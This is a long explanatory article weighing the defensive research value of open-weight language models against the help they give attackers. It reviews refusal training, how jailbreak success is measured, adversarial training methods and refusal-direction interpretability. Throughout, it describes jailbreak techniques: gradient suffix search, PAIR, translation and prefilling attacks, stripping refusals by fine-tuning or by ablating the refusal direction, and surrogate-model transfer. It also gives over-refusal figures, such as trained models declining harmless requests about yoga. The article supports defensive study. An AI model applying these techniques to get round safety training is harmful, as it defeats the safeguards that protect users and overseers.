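# The defensive value of open-weight models for research on jailbreak robustness

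## What do open weights allow a jailbreak researcher to do?

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, so anyone can download, run, inspect and alter the model. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss models are examples. Most such models are not open source in the usual sense, because their training code and data stay private (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through a chat page or programming interface that its developer controls.

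Developers of both open-weight and closed models train their chat models to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give the help it was trained to refuse. Much of the published research on resisting jailbreaks used open-weight models because its methods read or change what happens inside the model. But attackers can download the same weights. Whether the research is worth what attackers gain may differ between releases, and depends first on what researchers can do with the weights that they can't do through a chat window.

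### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably refuse harmful requests.

Developers add the habit of refusing afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts paired with the answers they want, then adjust the weights to make each token of those answers more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the data includes harmful prompts paired with refusals, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that if such examples make up about 5% of the training data, that is often enough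 to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

Large developers may then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its scoring. For models such as o3, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused. This worked on openly malicious requests but was unreliable on others. For example, o3 refused to explain how to light a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but supplied the figures for doing so when the request read like an engineering exercise. For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety, so a plainly dangerous answer scores zero however useful it is, and an unhelpful refusal scores low. When a model trained this way is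 jailbroken, the only sign may be how much detail the answer gives, which is harder to spot than a missing refusal.

The method used to train a model to refuse strongly affects how often it gives harmful answers. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to refuse in three ways: by plain fine-tuning, by fine-tuning on examples that reason about safety before answering, and by preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. On 420 prompts from the StrongREJECT test set, some of them disguised, the base model gave harmful answers to 65.5%, and the three trained versions to 34.3%, 6.7% and 1.2%. Part of the last improvement may come from the data, since the preference run used a differently built training set. The trained versions also refused 59.6%, 42.8% and 34.4% of harmless prompts that merely sound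 dangerous, compared with 6.0% for the base model. The experiment required a model from before any refusal training and the freedom to retrain it.

### Counting jailbreaks

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give formal names to the parts of a jailbreak test. The tester transforms a plain harmful request, for instance by adding a suffix or encoding it in another alphabet, and sends it to the target model. A judge, which may be a person, a word list or another model, then marks the target's answer 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed. In a direct attack the tester works out the transformation on the target itself, while a transfer attack uses a different model, the surrogate, for this step. Either attack may be optimized, meaning that a program searches for the wording that makes a harmful answer most likely.

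The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. For years each research group computed it in its own way, and Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine separate set-ups in earlier papers. Their benchmark fixes the procedure. It holds 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with images, ranging from cybercrime to copyright violation. For a behaviour *y*, the attack produces *N* prompts, and the target answers each with a fixed limit of 512 tokens, always taking the most probable next token. The rate is then

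$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

where *f(x_i)* is the target's answer to the *i*-th prompt and *c* is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. Even the limit on length matters: with the scoring common in earlier papers, changing it moved the rate by up to 30%.

Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to judge answers for most behaviours. It counts an answer as a success if the model did the harmful thing or clearly tried to, so broken spyware counts as much as working spyware. They chose this rule to separate a model's willingness from its skill, so a high success rate doesn't directly measure danger. They preferred an open judge because a closed one can change without warning or be gone within a year. Their first round tested 18 attack methods on 33 models, 24 open and 9 closed. No attack worked on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one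 attack.

Attack success rates measured outside a shared benchmark can be close to meaningless. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the answers in several ways. One attack translated each request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translated the answer back into English. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%. A Qwen3 model, instructed to grade how specific and convincing each answer was, gave it 2.7%. The scores differed so much because many answers only translated the request back into English, as 31 of 50 answers from the model Vicuna did.

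The number of attempts matters as well. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for a single attempt and about 60% for 90. The same group sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each, without a jailbreak, and the Qwen3 judge found at least one successful answer for half of the requests. A fall in the attack success rate to 5% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who judged the answers and how many tries the attacker had.

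### Three levels of access

The attacks and defences a researcher can try depend on how much of the model they can access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes white-box access, black-box access with output scores, and black-box access to generated text only. White-box access covers the parameters, gradients and activations. A gradient measures how a small change to each number in the model or its input would affect a chosen output, such as the probability that the answer begins with agreement. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer for a given token.

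| Operation | White-box | Text with token probabilities | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and judge the answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| See how close a refusal came to being an answer | Yes | Partly | No |
| Compute gradients | Yes | No | No |
| Read activations | Yes | No | No |
| Change activations | Yes | No | No |
| Retrain the model | Yes | Only through a developer's fine-tuning service, if there is one | Only through a developer's fine-tuning service, if there is one |
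| Repeat an experiment on the unchanged model | Yes, from a stored copy | Only while the developer keeps that version | Only while the developer keeps that version |

Researchers can still run many jailbreak tests through a text interface. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists fixed test sets, hand-written attacks, transfer attacks and automated searches that need no gradients. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend searching over text directly. But researchers cannot study or change a model's internals through a text interface, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that researchers using closed models did almost nothing with them except prompt them.

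Token probabilities give a tester a finer signal than text alone. Suppose rewording a prompt raises the chance that the answer opens with "Sure" from 0.1% to 2%. A tester who sees only text will probably get a refusal both times, but one who also sees the probabilities can tell that the rewording helped and keep going in that direction. Many providers don't offer this middle level of access, and it has been shrinking on the leading closed models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and found in 2025 that 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned token probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), OpenAI cut the number of candidate tokens it reports from 20 in GPT-4.1 to 5 in GPT-5.2, Google withdrew the feature from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and Anthropic has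 never offered it for Claude.

The last row of the table matters because, to show that a defence works, a researcher has to compare the same model with and without it, and others have to be able to repeat the comparison. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models do not allow this reliably, because developers update them, sometimes unannounced, and eventually withdraw them. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which scores shifted by as much as 60% when OpenAI replaced its March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones that June. Developers now routinely withdraw models. Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, and OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 and several others for shutdown on 23 October 2026 (*When the Model Retires*, 2026). *Critical Model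 Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that a third of language-processing papers since 2023 that used closed models relied on at least one that had been shut down by June 2026.

By contrast, the 2026 tests used Llama 2 and Vicuna, which came out in 2023. A stored copy does not guarantee identical results, since hardware, software and numerical precision also affect the output, but researchers can report those. The drawback of this permanence is that researchers can keep testing defences on models far behind the ones people use.

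### A defence that no text interface can test

Take gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI trained to refuse. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 36 layers, and the vector that passes through them holds 2,880 numbers for each token. Imagine a defender who wants to push that vector towards refusal at layer 20 whenever a request is harmful. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem write this kind of intervention as

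$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where *h* is the activation, *v* the direction of the push and *α* its strength.

To find *v*, the defender runs a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts through the model, records the 2,880 numbers at layer 20 for each prompt, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is known as a refusal direction. The defender then replaces *h* with *h'* in the model, tries several values of *α*, and measures attack success and needless refusals at each. The last and most important check is an adaptive attack, which is designed against this particular defence, such as a search for prompts that produce a harmful answer despite the push.

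A defender with only a text interface can't carry out even the first step. The interface accepts and returns only text, so the defender can't record *h* or insert *h'*.

Suppose the developer of a closed model installed the defence itself and asked outsiders to confirm that it works. They might see refusals rise from 20 in 50 to 40 in 50, but they could not tell whether the cause was *v*, a filter on the answers, a new hidden instruction or a quiet update. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that black-box access does not let a tester study filters separately from the rest of the system. The developer's own staff would not have this problem. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which outsiders can run whatever they like on a model but cannot copy it. So the example shows that testers need white-box access, but not that the weights must be published.

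### Defensive value and attack uplift

Publishing a model's weights permanently gives everyone white-box access. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall weights after release. OpenAI acknowledged in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that the company could not add protections or revoke access.

Attack uplift is the additional harm that attackers can do because of a release. They can misuse the released model itself by retraining it until it stops refusing, then running it on private machines where nobody monitors the requests. They can also use it as a surrogate to develop jailbreaks that transfer to closed models. They refine a prompt on the open model with gradients and unlimited private attempts, then send only the finished version to the closed model, so its developer never sees the failed drafts.

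Defensive value is the harm averted by defences that exist, or exist sooner, because a model's weights were released. A defence with a low attack success rate in a paper averts harm only if it also survives attackers who know about it and somebody puts it into a system that people might otherwise misuse.

The benefit and the risk of a release should both be compared with what would have happened without it. Bengio and colleagues define the marginal risk of a release as the risk it adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other technologies, and marginal benefit can be defined the same way. A release adds little defensive value if a researcher who developed a defence on that model could have used another open model that was already available. Similarly, an attacker who strips the safeguards from a new model gains little uplift if it can do no more than last year's. A known weakness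 of this comparison, which Bengio and colleagues also point out, is that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk but together add a large amount that nobody had to justify in any single decision.

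## What has adversarial training on open models achieved?

Ordinary refusal training uses harmful requests that a developer collected in advance. In adversarial training, a program also attacks the model as it learns, so that the model learns to refuse under attack. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the general idea as a min-max problem:

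$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in T}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here *x* is a harmful request, *y* the refusal it should get, *θ* the model's weights, and *δ* a change to the request, drawn from a set *T* of allowed changes. The loss *L* is high when the model behaves badly. The inner search looks for the change that raises *L* the most, and the outer update adjusts the weights to lower *L* under that change.

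For chat models, the inner search usually tries to make one particular harmful answer, or just its opening, as probable as possible. An example of such an opening is "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". The outer update then makes that answer less probable under the attack and a refusal more probable. It normally also includes some training on harmless conversations, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse everything.

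The search for attacks has to start again whenever the weights change. *MixAT* (2025), which introduced one of the later methods, reports a test in which the training attacks came only from the original model. The share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded doubled to 25% for Zephyr 7B and slightly more than doubled, to 52.5%, for Llama 3 8B. The trainer therefore needs gradients from every intermediate version of the model, which no text interface provides.

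### What one suffix costs

The best-known inner search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which appends a suffix of about 20 tokens to the request and keeps improving it. The suffix usually looks like gibberish. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes, far too many to try. Gradients help only a little, because they describe the effect of moving a token's vector by a tiny amount, and there is no other token a tiny distance away. So the search uses the gradient to pick promising swaps and then runs the model on each one to see which really helps. With the usual 512 candidates per step and about 500 steps, that makes

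$$500 \times 512 = 256{,}000$$

evaluations for one suffix and one request. Mazeika and colleagues put the time at 20 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, then a standard data-centre chip. If training took 500 updates and each needed eight new suffixes, the searches alone would take about 1,300 hours on one such chip.

### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues published a way round this in 2024, together with their HarmBench benchmark, and called it R2D2. It keeps a pool of 180 suffixes throughout training. For each update it takes eight of them, improves each by only five search steps against the current model, and puts them back. Every 50 updates it replaces a fifth of the pool with fresh starting points, so that the attacks stay varied. The loss for a suffixed request *x* with harmful target *t* and refusal *r* is

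$$-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big)\;-\;\log f_\theta(r\mid x)\;+\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{chat}}$$

where *f* is the probability the model gives to an answer and the last term is ordinary training on conversations. They started from the base version of Mistral 7B, and the run took 16 hours on eight A100s.

Suffix search succeeded against the resulting model on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. The improvement was smaller against attacks that look nothing like a suffix. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) measured this by comparing R2D2 with Mistral's own chat model, which had only ordinary refusal training. PAIR and TAP in the table below both use an attacking language model to rewrite the request until the target complies. The version of TAP shown there reuses prompts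 developed on another model.

| Test | Refusal-trained Mistral 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix search | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| TAP, transferred | 85.8% | 68.7% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% | 14.2% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| Conversation score (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 |

Human-written jailbreaks worked less well against R2D2 than before, so it clearly learned more than to recognise suffixes. But its robustness to PAIR, an attack that existed when it was trained, improved by only ten points. Training against one kind of attack seems to protect well against that kind and unpredictably against others.

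The comparison is flawed because the two models differ in more than adversarial training. Besides adversarial training, R2D2 had only supervised fine-tuning on top of the base model, while Mistral's chat model went through the company's own training process. This difference explains some of the gap in conversation scores, and perhaps in robustness. Mazeika and colleagues also gave the Mistral chat model a lower MT-Bench score, 6.5, which would put R2D2 half a point behind rather than 1.6 points.

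A model's conversation score also may not reflect how often it refuses requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused both "Tell me a story" and "Tell me how to build a bomb", but answered both when the request began with "Could you please". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands.

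### Attacking the embeddings instead

A language model converts each token into a vector, its embedding, before doing anything else with it. Xhonneux and colleagues let the inner search change these vectors directly, without requiring that the result match any real token. The search can then simply follow the gradient:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

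where *ŷ* is the harmful answer, *α* is the size of a step, and a limit on *δ* keeps each vector near where it started. They used ten steps. Each takes one forward pass, which computes the answer's probability, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. That is 20 passes per attack, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's five-step update and over 256,000 for a full suffix search.

Nobody can type such an attack, so it wasn't obvious that resisting it would help against real prompts. They tested this on five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, training small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Their main method, continuous adversarial training, uses a three-part loss like R2D2's. A variant compares the model's preference for the refusal with the original model's, so it doesn't need the harmless conversations.

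Much of the robustness carried over. On Zephyr 7B, the success rate of suffix search fell from 75% to 5% and PAIR's fell from 87.5% to 10%. On Mistral 7B, suffix search fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR fell only from 90% to 77.5%. The variant reduced both to zero on Phi-3-Mini, although an attack that put 64 examples of compliant answers before the request still worked 17.5% of the time. These figures come from 40 requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 points. Usefulness also fell, with MT-Bench scores dropping from 7.28 to 5.51 for Zephyr and from 6.74 to 5.81 for Mistral.

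Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes for R2D2's training run, about 700 times as many as for continuous adversarial training and 299 times as many as for the variant. They took R2D2's settings from its published code, which lists four times as many updates as the R2D2 paper. The difference in dollar cost is smaller. *MixAT* estimates $192 for R2D2 and $20 for continuous adversarial training on a 7-billion-parameter model. A university group that can download the weights could afford either.

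The evaluation included a method that its inventors call a simple adaptive attack, which broke Phi-3-Mini every time before adversarial training and never afterwards. But Xhonneux and colleagues used its published commands without redesigning it for their defence, so it was hardly adaptive. When they removed the limit on how far an attack could move the embeddings, the attack broke every model they had trained. Anyone with a downloaded copy of a model can do this, unlike people using a hosted service.

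### Attacking the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea further inside the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat a model as two functions, *f* for the layers up to some point and *g* for the rest, and disturb the activations that pass between them:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

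They chose the disturbance *δ* to make a specific harmful answer more likely. They reasoned that deeper layers represent ideas more than wording, so one disturbance there might stand in for many prompts. In practice, they disturbed four layers at once and combined this with embedding attacks and ordinary refusal training.

On Llama 3 8B, the full combination did better than refusal training alone against almost every attack. PAIR succeeded 3.3% of the time instead of 14.3%, and suffix search 0.9% instead of 3.9%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%, and the model still answered nearly all harmless requests. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the hidden-layer attacks, because the Llama 3 runs did not include embedding attacks on their own. On Llama 2 7B, the method used about 1/36 as many GPU-hours as R2D2 and matched or beat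 it on all but one measure. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak their Llama 3 model by hand.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) reported a less encouraging result for open models in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They removed the refusal direction from the activations of differently trained versions of Llama 2 7B, which only someone with the weights can do. The ordinary chat model then refused 20.4% of 520 harmful requests, a version with latent adversarial training refused 16.9%, and one trained against embedding attacks refused 38.1%. The difference between the first two figures is within the margin of error, so latent adversarial training gave no visible protection in this test. The researchers used an earlier form of the method, which disturbs only one layer and doesn't target a particular harmful answer.

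### The three methods under the same attacks

Each group had tested its method differently. *MixAT* tests all three methods on Zephyr 7B with the same 40 HarmBench requests and seven attacks, one of which is asking directly. The most useful column counts the model as failing on a request if any of the seven attacks worked, since a real attacker can try them all. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered.

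| Training | Suffix search | PAIR | Any of seven attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embedding attacks, retrained | 12.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Latent attacks, staying close to the original model | 45.0% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Latent attacks, with ordinary chat training | 20.0% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
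| Paraphrases and embedding attacks combined | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

By this measure, the 2024 methods left models open to some attack on at least half of the requests. The most resistant models also refused most of the harmless requests. The results for latent adversarial training may understate its robustness, because no Zephyr model trained that way was available and the *MixAT* group had to train its own. On Llama 3 8B, attacks broke the version that Sheshadri and colleagues released on 40% of requests, compared with 67.5% for the retrained version.

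Reports disagree on how often PAIR breaks R2D2. *MixAT* reports 7.5%, while Zou and colleagues report 59.9% and a table by Xhonneux and colleagues gives 60%, all for the same published model. For the Zephyr model that Xhonneux and colleagues released, the *MixAT* figure is instead the higher one, at 42.5% compared with 10% in their own test. PAIR's results depend on the attacking model and how long it keeps trying, so differences in set-up probably explain much of the disagreement. R2D2 is weak against attacks that don't use suffixes even if the PAIR results are set aside. In the *MixAT* tests, rephrasing requests with standard persuasion techniques broke it 65% of the time.

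### Training on a wider range of attacks

The last row of the table is *MixAT*'s own method. It first rewrites a harmful request with one of 40 persuasion techniques and then attacks the embeddings of the rewritten version, so the search, which takes little compute, starts from text an attacker might type. Training cost about $11 on Zephyr. The combined success rate of all seven attacks also fell to 25% on Llama 3 8B and 7.5% on Qwen2.5 32B, but those models answered only 40% and 47% of the harmless requests. None of the attacks was designed to defeat the method.

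A new attack undid much of this progress. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text rather than only continue it. They gave it a harmful answer and had it write a prompt that might have come before. These prompts read naturally and often work on several models. On Llama 3 8B, the prompts succeeded for 88% of requests against continuous adversarial training, 94% against latent adversarial training and 77% against a version of *MixAT* that also trained on suffixes.

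Hu and colleagues then trained on such prompts and added embedding attacks. At least one of their five attacks still succeeded on 36% of harmful requests to Llama 3 8B and 18% to Qwen2.5 14B, a large improvement on the older methods. But their training prompts came from the same generator as their hardest test, much as R2D2 was trained on suffixes. When they left embedding attacks out of training, the generated prompts succeeded only 23% of the time, but an attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded 88% of the time. They did not test any attack tailored to the finished defence. The share of harmless requests that Llama 3 answered fell from 66% to 46%.

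Other recent work changes the training objective and keeps the attacks as they are. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, point out that averaging the loss over all attacks lets a few very successful ones disappear among many failures. They replace the average with

$$\tau\,\log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(\mathcal{L}/\tau)\right]$$

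which gives harder cases more weight. If one attack produces a loss of 1 and another a loss of 3, the second counts about 7.4 times as much when *τ* is 1, but only 1.2 times as much when *τ* is 10. On Mistral 7B, this roughly halved the average success rate of four standard attacks against the preference-based variant of continuous adversarial training, from 44.1% to 20.6%. One version on Llama 3 8B stopped all the attacks but answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. All four models they used date from 2023 or 2024, and again no attack targeted the defence itself.

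*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) adds a term to the loss and tests the result on six existing attacks. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) drops the preset harmful answers from latent training, on the grounds that they repeatedly expose the model to the same few kinds of failure. Refusal-feature adversarial training removes the refusal direction as its inner attack.

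### Setting traps for the suffix search

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, train the model so that an attacker's search goes wrong, without running an inner search themselves. They pick 100 trap tokens that rarely occur in normal text, take random suffixes, and make a copy of each with one token replaced by a trap. The attacker's loss is low when a harmful answer is likely. Suppose a random suffix gives a loss of 3. Training pushes the loss for the trapped copy down to perhaps 2.5, so that the search selects it, but keeps it above a floor of perhaps 2, which is still too high for the model to comply.

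Two more terms make trap tokens look like the best available swap and make the model give a harmless answer that isn't worded as a refusal. Some attacks stop at the first response that isn't worded as a refusal, so these harmless answers make them stop too early. One such attack, AutoDAN, wrongly reported success in at least 96% of cases on all three models tested.

The defence reduced the reported attack success rate from 53% to 1%, but the 1% excludes jailbreaks that contain enough trap tokens for a filter to detect. Counting those, 124 of 1,500 attempts (8.3%) worked, and the filter would have caught 109 of them. Whoever runs the model has to run the filter, so it gives no protection once an attacker has a private copy. The defence made Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B slightly less useful and had a larger effect on Vicuna 13B, whose MMLU score fell from 54.6% to 50.4%.

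Du and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the traps. The search never succeeded, even when it avoided every trap token and ran for 4,000 steps. However, they adapted only the gradient-based suffix search, and only on Qwen2.5 7B, where it had worked just 28% of the time before the defence. They did not adapt a different suffix attack that had succeeded 94% of the time on the same model. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks unreliable, so this is a rather easy test. Making the search harder also does not remove the prompts that work. DrAttack, which splits a request into innocent-looking parts, still succeeded against the defended Qwen model 21% of the time.

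*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses attacks closer to those an informed attacker would use. For each combination of model and defence, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small attacking model that writes suffixes and jailbreak prompts against that target. Their defence, which trains on activations, made these attacks less successful on the open-weight reasoning models they tested. They released the attackers along with the defence so that others can repeat the test. They judged the risk of releasing the attackers acceptable partly because the attackers did not readily transfer to leading models.

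## What did finding a refusal direction give to defenders?

Adversarial training has to find an attack before the model can learn to resist it. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside models, offered a way to skip most of that search. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that one direction in a chat model's activation space largely controls whether the model refuses. If jailbreaks succeed by weakening the model's activations along that direction, a trainer can weaken those activations directly instead of searching for jailbreaks.

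### Measuring refusal along a line

The calculation is the subtraction that the imaginary defender of gpt-oss-120b would carry out. At a given layer, the refusal direction is

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S} h(x)$$

where *H* is a set of harmful requests, *S* a set of harmless ones, and *h(x)* the activation just after the model has read request *x*. Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind. Dividing *r* by its own length gives a vector *r̂* of length 1, and the dot product of *r̂* and *h(x)* measures how far a request lies along the direction.

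Real activations hold thousands of numbers, but two are enough to see how this works. Suppose harmless requests average (1, 1) and harmful ones average (4, 5). Then *r* = (3, 4), its length is 5, and *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8). A request with activation (2, 6) lies at

$$0.6\times 2 + 0.8\times 6 = 6.0$$

which is close to the harmful average of 6.4 and far from the harmless average of 1.4. If a jailbreak rewords the request so that its activation becomes (3, 0.5), the value drops to 2.2. On this measure the request now looks nearly harmless, although it asks for the same thing.

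Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each layer and token position gives a slightly different direction, so they tested the candidates on a separate set of prompts and kept the one that best controlled refusal with the least effect on other behaviour.

They then tested whether the direction was necessary for refusal by holding the value along it at zero while each model responded to 100 harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these before, but now they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. To test whether the direction was sufficient, they added *r* to the activations while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, and the models started refusing those. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, writing that yoga "can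 be dangerous and potentially harmful". A direction that only correlated with harmful topics would not have had these effects.

The claim that the direction is necessary for refusal needs some qualification. With the direction suppressed, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of a set of HarmBench requests without its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, but only 22.6% with it. Something other than the suppressed direction could evidently still produce refusals. The selection method also can't show that the direction is unique, because it picks one direction that works and doesn't look for others.

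### Training against a suppressed direction

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2024), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tested whether ordinary jailbreaks act on this direction. They collected successful attacks on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, made with suffix search, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates. On average, all four kinds of attack moved the activations along the direction, away from refusal, much more than chance would explain. When the researchers reset the activations' value along the direction to its usual level for plain harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working.

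The second result is weaker evidence than it seems. Raising the value makes a model refuse even questions about yoga, so it would probably also stop a jailbreak that worked in a completely different way. Yu and colleagues also compared the refusal direction with 99 random ones and found that the refusal direction from the last few layers was close to the most damaging. But 99 random directions are a very small sample of a space with thousands of dimensions, and a gradient search might well find a more damaging one.

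Their training method, refusal-feature adversarial training or ReFAT, doesn't need the direction to be the worst possible attack, only a useful stand-in for one. It replaces the inner search of adversarial training with a fixed guess:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta,\,h+\delta,\,y)\;\approx\;\mathcal{L}\big(\theta,\,h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r,\,y\big)$$

Here *y* is the refusal the model should give. In the example above, the request at 6.0 would be set to 0, and training would push the model to refuse it anyway, using whatever other signs of harm remain. ReFAT does this for a random share of the harmful requests and leaves harmless conversations alone. Because the weights keep changing, ReFAT recalculates the direction every four updates from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The finished model runs with nothing suppressed.

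The table gives attack success rates from Yu and colleagues' own comparison, averaged over three judges. The last two columns show the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered, and the number of forward and backward passes per training step. Ordinary fine-tuning needs one forward pass and one backward pass.

| Model and training | Suffix search | PAIR | Direction suppressed | Harmless requests answered | Forward / backward passes |
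|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% | – |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 90.2% | 2,566 / 6 |
| Embedding attacks | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 96.6% | 11 / 11 |
| Latent attacks | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% | 1.5 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% | – |
| Embedding attacks | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% | 83.6% | 11 / 11 |
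| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 88.4% | 1.5 / 1 |
| Gemma 7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% | 89.2% | – |
| Embedding attacks | 14.9% | 14.8% | 64.4% | 87.9% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 88.7% | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT performed far better than the other methods when the refusal direction was suppressed, but its training had included exactly that attack. Its PAIR results are more informative because it had not been trained against PAIR, yet it had the lowest attack success rate on all three models. On Llama 3, training against embedding attacks and training against latent attacks each gave slightly better protection than ReFAT against suffix attacks.

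ReFAT takes much less compute than R2D2, though the saving is smaller than Yu and colleagues report. They say ReFAT needs 1,700 times fewer total passes, but that figure matches the forward passes alone. ReFAT needs 2.5 forward and backward passes combined, and R2D2 needs 2,572, a ratio of about 1,030. Compared with embedding and latent attacks, the saving is about ninefold.

ReFAT's failures reveal a weakness in the measured direction. Several of the suffixes that still worked made the model answer in Italian or slang. The harmless requests used to calculate the direction were in standard English, so the model had been trained to do without a signal of harm specific to that kind of text. Yu and colleagues suggest calculating the direction from more varied requests.

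### DeepRefusal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this idea in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. Their method, DeepRefusal, suppresses the refusal direction during training at randomly chosen layers and tokens, each with a probability of one half. It also begins some training answers with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply and teaches the model to stop and refuse. They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a run took about 45 minutes on one A100 GPU.

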